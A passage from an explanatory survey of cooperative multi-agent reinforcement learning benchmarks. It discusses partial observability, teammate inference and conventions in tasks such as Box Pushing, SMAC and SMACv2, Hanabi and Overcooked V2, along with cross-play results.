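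Nothing in this variant requires two robots, but timing matters more than in the original. If one box goes in a step before the other, the team gets 100 and the episode ends. If the robot that is ahead waits a step so that both boxes go in together, the team gets about 196. A robot should therefore wait for its teammate, but it may not need to infer anything about it. The rules list no failed moves, so robots that start from known positions can stay synchronized by counting steps.

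Counting takes memory. The robot usually sees an empty cell ahead, which looks the same before and after the point where it should turn. A reactive policy can be optimal only if the layout happens to put a wall or a box wherever the robot needs to change direction.

*On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) keeps both kinds of box but uses a grid of size 30, with robots that still see one cell ahead. It compares QMIX with several related methods. With the older methods, the robots wandered until one of them pushed a small box to the goal. With DuelMIX, the paper's new method, both robots went straight to the small boxes and delivered them simultaneously. DuelMIX improved how the robots found the boxes and timed their actions, but neither outcome involves the large box, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind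 of team can work out when a partner is ready to push.

A score of 100 can mean that two robots moved the large box together or that one robot pushed a small box alone. Comparing Box Pushing results across papers requires checking the grid, the boxes, the chance that a move fails, and what happens after a delivery.

### Recycling Robots and Meeting in a Grid

Recycling Robots is the benchmark version of the office task from the first section. Both robots must pick up a large item together, and each robot sees only its own battery level.

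Lyu and colleagues say that the robots must estimate each other's battery from their histories and that a reactive policy can't be optimal. Later in the same paper, they count the task among those where reactive policies do well. Both statements make sense because a robot's history contains little information about the other's battery. In the usual version, each robot's battery drains according to its own actions only, so a robot's own readings carry no evidence about the other's battery. It can estimate that battery only from the policy the two robots learned together and the number of steps since the start.

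Suppose, as before, that a large item is worth 5 to the pair and a small one 2 to a robot alone, and that searching for a large item leaves a full battery low 70% of the time. If the robots consider only the immediate reward, they should search for a large item on the first step, when both batteries are full. On the second step, if a robot's battery is still full, the probability that its teammate's is also full is 0.3. Searching for a large item is then worth an expected 1.5, so the robot should take a small one for 2. The robot should act differently on the two steps, even though it sees a full battery both times. A reactive policy can't do this, but a policy that also uses the time step can, and under these rules no policy needs more information than that.

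The teams that Lyu and colleagues trained on this task never learned to collect large items. This may be because a robot that tries for a large item before its teammate has learned to do the same gets nothing, rather than because of a memory problem.

In Meeting in a Grid, two agents start in different cells and earn a point for every step they spend in the same one. Each sees its own location but not the other's. During training, they can agree to meet in a particular cell, such as the centre, and wait there. This requires only each agent's current location, so a reactive policy can be optimal. As with the batteries, an agent's history of its own locations reveals nothing about where its teammate is.

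This holds for agents that see their own location. The planning literature also has a version with only two possible observations, too few to tell even four cells apart, so an agent needs its history to work out where it is. The best known value for 20 steps is 14.69, and Koops and colleagues give an upper bound of 17.13. They explain that their search has trouble finding the good policies because those policies include moves that look poor in the short run.

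### Capture Target

In Capture Target, two agents chase a target on a square grid whose edges wrap around. In Lyu and colleagues' 2021 version, the grids range from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 and the target moves one cell to the right on every step. The agents can move in four directions or stay, and with probability 0.1 they end up in a neighbouring cell by accident. An agent always sees its own location but fails to see the target 30% of the time. The team gets a single point, and only when both agents are on the target at once. An episode lasts at most 60 steps.

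History helps here because the target moves one column per step, so an agent that has seen it once can work out where it is from then on. A reactive agent can't do this, but when the target disappears from view it can move right, which keeps its distance to the target the same. It gets closer on only 70% of the steps, so its chase takes about 40% longer. A reactive policy is therefore not optimal, though it may come close on a small grid with 60 steps to spare.

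The agents must meet at the target, but neither would benefit from knowing where the other is. Reaching the target early carries no penalty, so an agent's best plan is to get there as quickly as it can and move with the target until its teammate arrives.

### Move Box and Find Treasure

In Move Box, a task from a public collection of grid worlds, two agents carry a heavy box that neither can carry alone. They earn a reward of 10 for delivering it to the nearer of two destinations and 100 for the farther one. The best choice is the same in every episode, so the agents don't have to remember or infer anything to make it. If they can see where they and the box are, a reactive policy can be optimal.

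The hard part of Move Box is learning to choose the far destination. If the near destination is three joint moves away and the far one ten, and an untrained pair agrees on a useful move half the time, the pair reaches the near one in 1 attempt out of 8, for an average of 1.25 points, and the far one in about 1 out of 1,000, for an average of 0.1. Each agent then has good reason to head for the near destination, which makes the far one even less attractive to its teammate. Researchers call this a shadowed equilibrium. Lyu and colleagues found in 2021 that teams with decentralised critics and teams with joint-history critics both settled for the 10 points. A low score on Move Box is therefore a sign of poor exploration and is no evidence of whether the agents can cope with hidden information.

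In Find Treasure, both agents start in one room and the treasure, worth 100, is in another. The door between the rooms is open only while an agent stands on a switch, so one agent has to hold it open while the other goes through. The agents can settle these roles in training, with the first always taking the switch and the second always heading for the door. Lyu and colleagues cite this as a task that is clearly partially observable but has an optimal policy that doesn't need the history.

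### The tasks side by side

| Task | What an agent doesn't see | What its history adds | Does a convention suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Pushing, planning version | Everything except the cell ahead | Its own position, and whether its teammate has reached the large box | Almost, over three steps: a blind routine earns 65.27 out of 66.08. Longer games need the observations |
| Small Box Pushing | Everything except the cell ahead | Its own position and the time elapsed | Yes, if the starting positions are known and moves never fail |
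| Recycling Robots | The teammate's battery | The time step, and so how likely the teammate's battery is to be full | Yes, if each robot follows a timetable and adjusts it to its own battery |
| Meeting in a Grid, own location visible | The teammate's location | Nothing | Yes, a fixed meeting place |
| Capture Target | The teammate, and the target 30% of the time | Where the target is between sightings | For dealing with the teammate, yes. For finding the target, no |
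| Move Box | Which destination the teammate is heading for | Nothing that affects the choice of destination | Yes, always the far destination |
| Find Treasure | Much of what lies outside its own surroundings | Nothing | Yes, fixed roles |

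## What does the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge test?

Researchers can compute the best policy for a short game of Dec-Tiger and a near-optimal one for Box Pushing, so they can calculate how much reward the team loses because information is hidden. Nobody can do this for a SMAC battle with dozens of units. To find out how much memory or teammate inference a battle requires, researchers have to train agents, take information away from them and measure how often they still win.

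SMAC takes its battles from StarCraft II, a game in which players build an economy, raise an army and try to destroy their opponent. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the fighting. Players call this part of the game micromanagement, in which they steer each soldier individually so that the army deals as much damage and takes as little as possible.

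### The rules

Each soldier, or unit, in the allied army is one agent. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy army. It follows hand-written rules, does not learn, and orders its units to attack as soon as the fight begins. StarCraft units normally shoot back when attacked, but SMAC turns this behavior off for the allied units only, so each agent has to learn to defend itself.

At each step, an agent can move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack one particular enemy. Medivacs, which are flying medical units, heal an ally instead of attacking. The environment gives each agent a list of its currently valid actions, and an agent can attack only enemies within its shooting range. Every type of unit has a sight range of 9 and a shooting range of 6. A Zealot, which fights hand to hand, can therefore choose to attack an enemy at a distance of 6, and will then walk up to it.

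An agent's observation contains the distance, relative position, health, shield (a second layer of health that some units have) and type of each ally and enemy within sight. It can also contain the nearby terrain and the last action of each visible ally, but the 2019 experiments left both out. An agent cannot tell from its observation whether an ally is dead or too far away to see.

During training, a centralised method can also use the state, which contains the position and condition of every unit on the map, the last action of every agent, the healing energy Medivacs have left, and the time until each of the other allied units can fire again.

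The team earns one point for each point of damage it deals, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, and the total is scaled so that the maximum is about 20. Papers mostly report the win rate instead, counting a fight that runs out of time as a defeat. A team can earn a substantial reward without ever winning. On a map where 5 Marines fight 6, each Marine has 45 health, so the unscaled maximum is 6 × 45 + 6 × 10 + 200 = 530. A team that kills five enemies in every fight but loses to the sixth without hurting it earns 275 points per fight, or 10.4 after scaling, and has a win rate of zero.

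### The maps and the first scores

Each map fixes the two armies and where they start. The 2019 set has 14 maps, whose names abbreviate the armies. For example, 3s5z has three ranged Stalkers and five Zealots on each side. The largest map has 27 learning agents. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper on QMIX, lists this number among the benchmark's distinguishing features.

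The next table compares QMIX with a simple rule hand-written by Samvelyan and colleagues, in which the whole team attacks the closest enemy until it dies, then the next closest. The rule ignores the limits on what each agent can see.

| Map | Allies | Enemies | Simple rule wins | QMIX wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | 0% | 100% |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | 90% | 99% |
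| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 42% | 97% |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 81% | 97% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | 12% | 97% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | 0% | 87% |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | 43% | 85% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | 0% | 70% |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 0% | 69% |
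| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 0% | 58% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 0% | 49% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | 0% | 3% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 0% | 2% |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 0% | 1% |

The simple rule never wins on nine maps, although it uses the position of every unit. Agents with limited sight win most of their fights on several of these maps because they move more skillfully. On 3s_vs_5z, the Stalkers have to kite, which means retreating from the Zealots, turning to fire, and retreating again. On corridor, the six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that the Zerglings can't surround them. Samvelyan and colleagues suspect that poor exploration held the agents back on many of the hardest maps. If so, those maps pose the same difficulty as Move Box on a larger scale.

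### What an agent misses in a small fight

Agents in SMAC can see to a distance of 9 and shoot to a distance of 6, so an enemy that an agent can't see is too far away to be the target of its next shot. Allies also see much the same things. If two allies are within 3 of each other, each sees every enemy that the other can shoot, because 3 + 6 = 9. At a distance of 6, each still sees about three-quarters of the area that the other can shoot into.

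An invented fight illustrates what the agents still have to infer. Allies A and B face enemies X, W and Y. One more shot will kill X, and W and Y are unhurt.

| Unit | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|
| X, nearly dead | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| W | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Y | 9.2 | 5.7 |

Suppose allied units A and B are fighting enemies W, X and Y, and X is nearly dead. A can shoot X or W, and B can shoot X or Y. One of them should finish X while the other starts on a fresh enemy. A can't see Y, so X looks like B's only target. If A concludes that B will shoot X, it shoots W. But B sees that A can reach X, so it may leave X to A and shoot Y. Then X survives and fires again. To avoid this, A would have to estimate whether B has a target that A can't see, which would be teammate inference.

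The team can also use a convention learned in training, such as having the lowest-numbered agent within range of a nearly dead enemy finish it. A and B see each other and X, so both can work out who is within range. A shoots X, B shoots Y, and A never needs to know that Y exists. The rule fails when two agents can both reach X but stand on opposite sides of it, more than 9 apart, and can't see each other. The 2019 agents could easily learn such rules because they all shared one network that received the agent's number as an input.

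Agent A can often also tell from its observation whom its allies are targeting. When the observation includes allies' last actions, A can read the targets directly. When it doesn't, A can watch X's health. A Marine's shot removes 6 points from another Marine, so if X loses 12 and A fired once, someone else fired at X too.

If an ally, C, disappears from agent A's observation, C is either dead or out of range, and the difference matters when A decides whether to advance or fall back. A reactive policy can't distinguish the two cases. A recurrent policy can often infer which is more likely from C's last appearance. C is probably dead if it had little health and two enemies beside it, and probably alive if it was healthy and near the edge of A's sight range. When the army stays bunched together, though, an ally that disappears has usually died.

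*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information each number in an agent's observation carries about what its teammates have just done. In a StarCraft II fight with eight agents, the numbers describing visible teammates carried the most. This is consistent with agents learning about each other mainly by looking, although the measurement doesn't show how much of this information an agent needs.

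### Meaningful partial observability

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, a paper that presents a revised version of the benchmark, give a stricter test of whether hidden information matters. In their terms, a task has meaningful partial observability if one agent observes something that

- is relevant to what another agent should do now or later,
- is unknown to that other agent, and
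- cannot be inferred from the other agent's own observation.

They argue that SMAC has little of it. Armies start close together, so the enemy is easy to find. Agents also see farther than they can shoot, so a team can manage without communication by walking into range and attacking whatever it sees.

The three conditions for meaningful partial observability identify tasks in which information is truly split between agents, but they don't establish that an agent's best action depends on estimating what its teammate knows. Dec-Tiger meets all three, yet while both agents listen, each only has to count its own sounds.

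### Winning by the clock

If a fight always starts the same way and nothing in it is random, the same sequence of joint actions always produces the same fight. The team can then follow a script, which is a convention that covers the entire fight. For example, agent 3 walks left for four steps, attacks enemy 2, then steps back. The agents don't need observations or any reasoning about their teammates, since each can rely on the others to follow their parts.

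SMAC's fights always start the same way, but they contain some randomness. To test whether this randomness matters, Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop policies and compared them with ordinary policies that also received the observations. Critics in both groups could use the state during training. The experiments used MAPPO first, then QMIX on the maps that MAPPO's open-loop policies had not completely solved.

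| Maps | Result without observations |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | MAPPO wins as often as with observations |
| 27m_vs_30m, 8m_vs_9m | High win rates, though well below those with observations |
| MMM2 | QMIX learns a good policy |
| 2c_vs_64zg | QMIX learns a good policy, MAPPO learns nothing |
| 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z, corridor | Neither learns a good policy |

The open-loop policies in this table still received the list of valid actions, which shows them which enemies are alive and within shooting range. If five agents share one fixed order of preference (attack enemy 1 if possible, otherwise enemy 2, and so on, and walk forward if no enemy is in range), they will all fire at enemy 1 when they can reach it, then switch together to enemy 2 once enemy 1 dies and drops off the list. They coordinate their fire, a basic skill the benchmark was meant to teach, without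 any observation beyond the list. So the experiment shows that the timestep and a list of enemies in range are enough on many maps, but it doesn't show that agents need no information about the fight. It is still strong evidence that agents on those maps don't need to observe their teammates, because for every unit except a Medivac the list contains nothing about allies.

In the open-loop runs on 2c_vs_64zg, one algorithm failed and the other succeeded. A failed run can mean that a map requires observations, or only that the algorithm didn't find a script that works. The four maps in the bottom row are therefore the most likely to need observations, but this isn't proven.

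### Predicting the outcome with the observation hidden

In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX teams normally and recorded thousands of their fights. They then trained a new network to reproduce QMIX's estimates of the team's future reward with parts of the observations and the state hidden. If the new network could do this with everything hidden, the fights must run much the same way every time.

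The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) as a percentage of the average estimate.

| Map | Nothing hidden | Allies hidden | Enemies hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 1.8 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| corridor | 3.7 | 6 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 4.1 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 5.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 12 |
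| 5m_vs_6m | 14 | 16 | 18 | 21 |

The error stays below 10% on five of these seven maps when everything is hidden. Hiding only the allies' positions raises the error by at most one percentage point, so those positions add almost nothing to the network's prediction of how the fight will go.

This result doesn't show that an agent can ignore its allies when it picks a target. On 27m_vs_30m, one hit on a Marine earns the team about 0.065 on the scaled range. The typical error on that map is 0.34 with everything visible and 0.49 with everything hidden, so even the better-informed network is off by about five hits. The experiment can show that the general course of a fight is predictable, but it is too coarse to show whether wasting a shot on a dying enemy depends on information that an agent lacks.

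The predictable course of the fights may also explain why corridor looks easy here but hard in the open-loop test. The recorded fights came from a team that had already learned the map, and a skilled team may win in much the same way each time. An agent in the open-loop test still has to find that way of winning.

### Where memory helps

Samvelyan and colleagues compared QMIX with and without a recurrent network on two maps. The recurrent network made no difference on 3s5z, but it was crucial for learning to kite on 3s_vs_5z. A kiting Stalker should turn around when its weapon is ready to fire again, but the reload time is part of the state and not of the observation. Judging by these rules, the recurrent network may help because the agent has to remember when it last fired. If so, the agent is remembering something about itself and nothing about its teammates.

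Jeon, Cho and Sung (2026), in *STAIRS-Former*, found a related pattern in HiSSD, a newer method that uses a transformer, a network that assigns a weight to each part of its input. On fights with three or four Marines a side, HiSSD spread its weights almost evenly and made little use of the input that summarises the past. They attribute this to the network's single layer and crude form of memory, and propose a deeper network. But there may be little worth remembering in such small fights, and the weights alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

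### SMACv2

To make scripts useless, Ellis and colleagues changed three things in SMACv2.

1. The environment draws the teams at random for each fight. Each of the game's three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, has its own maps with three types of unit. Two types come up with probability 0.45 each, and a special one, such as the Medivac, with probability 0.1. If the armies are the same size, the enemy gets the same mix.
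2. The starting positions are random. In some fights, the allies start scattered over one half of the map and the enemies start at the mirror-image positions. In others, the allies start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.
3. Units have the sight and attack ranges of the real game, except that no attack range is shorter than 2.

Agents also observe their own position on the map. The benchmark has 15 maps, five for each race: 5 units against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11, and 20 against 23.

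With five agents, any particular assignment of types to agents comes up in fewer than 2% of fights, so an agent can't know its own type or position in advance. Open-loop policies failed to learn well on any map, including those where ordinary policies won often. In the prediction experiment, hiding everything in the five-unit fights also raised the error more for every race than it did on any of the original maps: from 6% to 18% for Protoss, from 9% to 24% for Terran and from 16% to 33% for Zerg.

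SMACv2 therefore requires agents to use what they observe, but not necessarily to reason about what their teammates see. Its mirror-image starts even reveal where some hidden enemies are. An agent can work out one enemy's starting position from its own, and another from each ally it can see.

In further experiments with MAPPO on the five-unit maps, win rates rose to nearly 100% when starting positions were fixed. Using teams of a single unit type also made the task easier, while the changed ranges made little difference. Replacing the recurrent network with a reactive one lowered the win rate considerably, but the reactive agents still learned reasonable policies. The drop was relatively larger for Zerg. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this is because Zerg teams include Banelings, which explode and hurt everything nearby, so agents have reason to spread out and then see less of each other.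 They attribute the difficulty mainly to the variety of fights that a policy must handle, and only partly to hidden information.

### When only one ally can see an enemy

SMACv2 includes a separate variant, the extended partial observability challenge, to make partial observability meaningful. The first ally to see an enemy sees it normally from then on. For each other ally, the environment randomly decides once whether that ally can see the enemy. With probability p, the ally sees the enemy whenever the enemy is within range, and otherwise the enemy stays invisible to it. If the first observer dies, the next ally to come within range replaces it, and the environment draws again for the rest.

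The recommended setting is p = 0, in which only one ally at a time can see each enemy. Six allies fight five enemies, so at least one ally sees no enemy. It can still attack by choosing an enemy that happens to be in range. A list of valid actions would reveal which enemies are in range, so this variant removes it, and an invalid attack does nothing. An agent that can't see the enemies has to watch its teammates instead. If an ally stops advancing, for example, it has probably found a target.

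Ellis and colleagues ran QMIX and MAPPO with three values of p. At p = 1, where everyone sees normally, the agents came close to solving some of the maps. At p = 0 they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and p = 0.5 was about as hard. Before the researchers removed the list of valid actions, results at p = 0 and p = 1 had differed little, which supports the suspicion that the list accounted for much of the open-loop result.

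Better teammate inference could recover at most the gap between p = 0 and p = 1. Part of that gap may be impossible to recover, like the 7.82 points in three-step Dec-Tiger. But in the StarCraft variant, nobody knows the best possible win rate at p = 0, or therefore how much the low scores could improve.

### Where scores stand

By 2022, several methods won nearly every fight on most of the original maps, including maps where QMIX had scored close to zero in 2019. Independent learners, which never use the global state, also did well. Such maps leave little room to show that a new method is better.

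SMACv2 left more room for improvement than the original SMAC. Ellis and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps. Win rates were roughly even when the armies were the same size and very low when the enemy had extra units, especially with 20 units against 23. Zerg maps were the hardest for every method. QMIX generally did best, with a large lead over MAPPO on two Protoss maps, but MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so access to the state gave MAPPO's critic little advantage.

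In 2026, researchers still use these fights, but often to study other questions, which makes their scores hard to compare with older ones, such as a 2019 win rate on 3s5z. Jeon and colleagues train one policy on recorded fights from several maps and test it on army sizes it did not see in training. They report the best results so far in that setting on both SMAC and SMACv2. Lee and colleagues measure how well a team still performs when an adversary blanks out what agents see of each other, or when some agents are missing.

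### SMAX and the trouble with comparing versions

StarCraft II is slow to train on. Samvelyan and colleagues reported that one training run on one map took 8 to 16 hours. SMAX, part of the JaxMARL software library, simulates a simplified version of the fights without running the game. It does this on a graphics card, which can run a great many fights in parallel. SMAX uses map names from SMAC, such as 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m, and the same basic actions of moving in four directions, stopping, and attacking a particular enemy. It also has versions of the random fights in SMACv2.

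SMAX's fights differ from SMAC's, however. SMAX leaves out Medivacs, Colossi and Banelings, gives Protoss units extra health in place of shields, has no terrain, and controls the enemy with its own rules. Half of the reward in SMAX comes from damage and half from winning, whereas in SMAC's 5m_vs_6m the win bonus makes up 38% of the total. SMAX agents can also observe how soon a weapon will be ready, while a Stalker in SMAC has to remember its last shot. A map with the same name may therefore require memory in SMAC but not in SMAX.

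Scores can differ even between papers that use the real game. The 2019 results came from version 4.6.2 of StarCraft II, while many later papers used version 4.10, and SMAC's developers warn that performance is not always comparable between versions. Samvelyan and colleagues also asked researchers to leave the observations, state, maps, time limits and enemy difficulty unchanged, but one influential set of MAPPO results came from a modified SMAC with different observations and a different state. Ellis and colleagues chose not to adopt those changes. SMACv2 fixed a bug in the original reward function that could reward the allied team when enemies healed.

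## Which tasks make a teammate's knowledge the main thing to infer?

In the extended partial observability challenge of SMACv2, an agent that can't see the enemies has to watch its allies. Several other benchmarks build the whole task around this kind of dependence, where one agent needs a fact that it can learn only from a teammate's messages or behavior.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who each see everyone's cards except their own. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a benchmark because good play depends on reasoning about what teammates believe and intend.

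The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
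- Discard a card, which wins back a token.
- Play a card, even without knowing what it is. If it is the next card for its colour's stack, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. A team that loses all three scores 0.

In Hanabi, completing a stack also wins back a hint token. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of every card they need to play. A hint therefore has to convey more than its literal content.

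Suppose Ann and Ben have just started a game of Hanabi, and Ann tells Ben that one of his cards is red. The red stack is empty, so the card is playable only if it is a 1. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so going by the literal hint alone, Ben can play it safely with probability 30%, too low to risk a life. But Ann can see the card and chose to use a hint token on it. How much Ben can infer from that choice depends on how Ann uses hints.

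| How often Ann hints a red card | Chance that the card is a 1 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as often if it is playable | 81% |
| Equally often whether or not it is playable | 30% |
| Ten times as often if it is not playable, as a warning to keep it | 4% |

The first row comes from Bayes' rule: 0.3 × 10 / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.81. Ben should play the card if the first row describes Ann and keep it if the last row does.

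Bard and colleagues work through a similar hint in a four-player game. The hinter points out a player's red card, which is a 1, although another teammate holds a blue 1 that would also be worth hinting. The player can infer that the red card is playable too, because otherwise the hinter would have chosen the blue 1. The player may also infer that they hold another 1 that is not playable, since the hinter would probably have named the rank if they didn't.

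Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. In the same game, the hinter tells Player 2 that one of their cards is a 2. The card is the red 2, which can't be played yet, but Player 2 will probably think it is the playable white 2. Player 1 moves before Player 2 and can see that the card is red. The hint makes sense only if Player 1 holds the red 1 without knowing it, so Player 1 plays their newest card. Player 2 can then play the red 2, and the team places two cards for one token. Player 1 has to work out what the hinter expected Player 2 to believe.

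Agents that train together can replace this reasoning with a convention about what a red hint means. Tessera and colleagues found that agents without memory did almost as well as recurrent ones in the two-player game.

### Three particle tasks

The Multi-Particle Environments are simple tasks in which agents move around a plane among landmarks. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these tasks, which differ in where an agent finds the information it needs.

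In Speaker-Listener, a stationary speaker sees which landmark is the goal, and a listener has to go there. The listener learns the goal only from the speaker's messages, each made up of three numbers. With three landmarks, the speaker can use one signal for each, and there are six equally good ways to match signals to landmarks. The pair settles on one of these codes in training, and the listener then only has to decode the signal. If the listener is paired with a speaker from another training run, their codes agree on one landmark in three on average, so the listener does no better than guessing.

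In Simple Reference, both agents move, and each sees the other's goal but not its own. They communicate over a channel ten numbers wide. An agent's partner can repeat the goal in every message, so the agent can read it from its latest observation and has less need to remember it.

In Simple Spread, the agents have to cover all the landmarks without bumping into each other. Each agent can see the landmarks but doesn't know which one each teammate is heading for. It can work this out by comparing a teammate's positions from one step to the next. A convention would also work, such as giving the leftmost landmark to the first agent. Recurrent policies beat reactive ones on all three tasks, by the widest margin on Speaker-Listener.

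### Playing with a stranger

If two agents share an arbitrary code, their joint score doesn't reveal it, because each always plays with the partner that learned the same code. A simple check is to train several teams separately and then mix their members. Researchers call an agent's score with its training partner its self-play score, and its score with an agent from another run its cross-play score. Zero-shot coordination is the search for training methods that let separately trained agents cooperate the first time they meet.

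*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players who train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

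The same thing happens in Hanabi on a larger scale. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one of the strongest methods of the time, varying the random seed and the shape of the network. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners, but only 2.52 when paired with each other. In one case, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its unfamiliar partner took it to mean "play your second card".

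Their remedy, Other-Play, relabels the colours at random and separately for each agent in every training game. A code that gives red a special meaning can't form, because one agent's red may be the other's green. Cross-play scores rose to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable. Self-play scores stayed at about 24. But some codes survive the relabelling. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

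Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

Most cross-play tests pair agents trained by the same program with different random seeds. Independent programmers would implement the details differently, which could lead to different conventions. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using Other-Play on Yokai, a cooperative game in which players peek at face-down cards and try to group them by colour. They wrote 22 variants of the program and kept the 11 that played well with their own partners. Agents averaged 4.89 when paired within a variant and 4.85 when paired across variants. Changing only the random seed is therefore a fair test for this method on this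 game, although the variants all shared one author's understanding of the algorithm.

### Why the original Overcooked tests little of this

In Overcooked, based on the video game of that name, two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They carry onions to a pot, fetch a plate, and deliver the soup for a shared reward. The benchmark is popular for studying cooperation between people and AI, and partners unfamiliar with each other often fail at it. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has private information for the other to infer, and each has to predict only what the other will do next.

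Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, suspected that many of the failures happen simply because a partner with slightly different habits creates situations that an agent never met in training, such as a plate on an unusual counter, and the agent freezes. To test this, they trained ten agents separately in the usual way and ten more whose training episodes started from a wider range of situations. They collected these situations by pairing the agents with each other and saving every tenth state. The agents still trained only with their own partners, so they could not learn a shared convention.

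| Layout | Usual training, own partner | Usual training, stranger | Wider starts, own partner | Wider starts, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

On two layouts, strangers cooperated well from the start. On Forced Coordination, training from a wider range of starting states nearly closed the gap between strangers and training partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mostly from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. That conclusion fits Forced Coordination best. On Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, strangers still scored 71 and 44 points less than training partners, and some of that gap may come from conventions, such as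 which way to walk around the kitchen.

### Overcooked V2

Gessler and colleagues then redesigned the game so that the cooks need each other's information. Each cook sees only a limited area. The kitchen stocks several ingredients, and the game picks a recipe at random. A sign shows the recipe only to a nearby cook. In the new layouts, one cook can see the sign and the other has to do at least some of the cooking without it.

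The layouts come in three types, each with a simpler and a harder version:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to the other, at a cost in points. Cooks that train together avoid the cost by agreeing on a free signal, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the counter. With a stranger, the signal means nothing.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the cooks find out whether a delivery was correct. Suppose the informed cook puts an onion on the counter, and its partner guesses a recipe and gets it wrong. If there are only two recipes, both cooks now know what the onion means. No convention fixed beforehand can do this with a stranger, because the two have to build one as they play.
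- In Demo Cook, the cooks get neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can show the recipe by putting the first ingredient in the pot, and the other has to understand why.

The main experiment trained ten teams with each of four methods: ordinary self-play, self-play with the wider starts, Other-Play, and Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent to work with self-play agents and their earlier versions. The table gives average scores, which can be negative because the team loses points for mistakes such as delivering the wrong dish.

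| Layout | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, stranger | Best of the four methods, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 6 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | 6 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 (wider starts) |
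| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 (Other-Play) |

Agents trained with the wider starts, which had helped so much in the original game, scored below zero with strangers on all four Grounded Coordination and Test-Time Protocol layouts because they relied on signals that only their training partners understood. Fictitious Co-Play did best with strangers on those layouts, but partly because it learned too little to form many private conventions. On the simple Test-Time Protocol layout, it scored only 35 with its own partner.

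The good self-play scores in the same table do not, on their own, show whether a team infers the recipe from behaviour or has memorised a code.

### Coding agents as strangers

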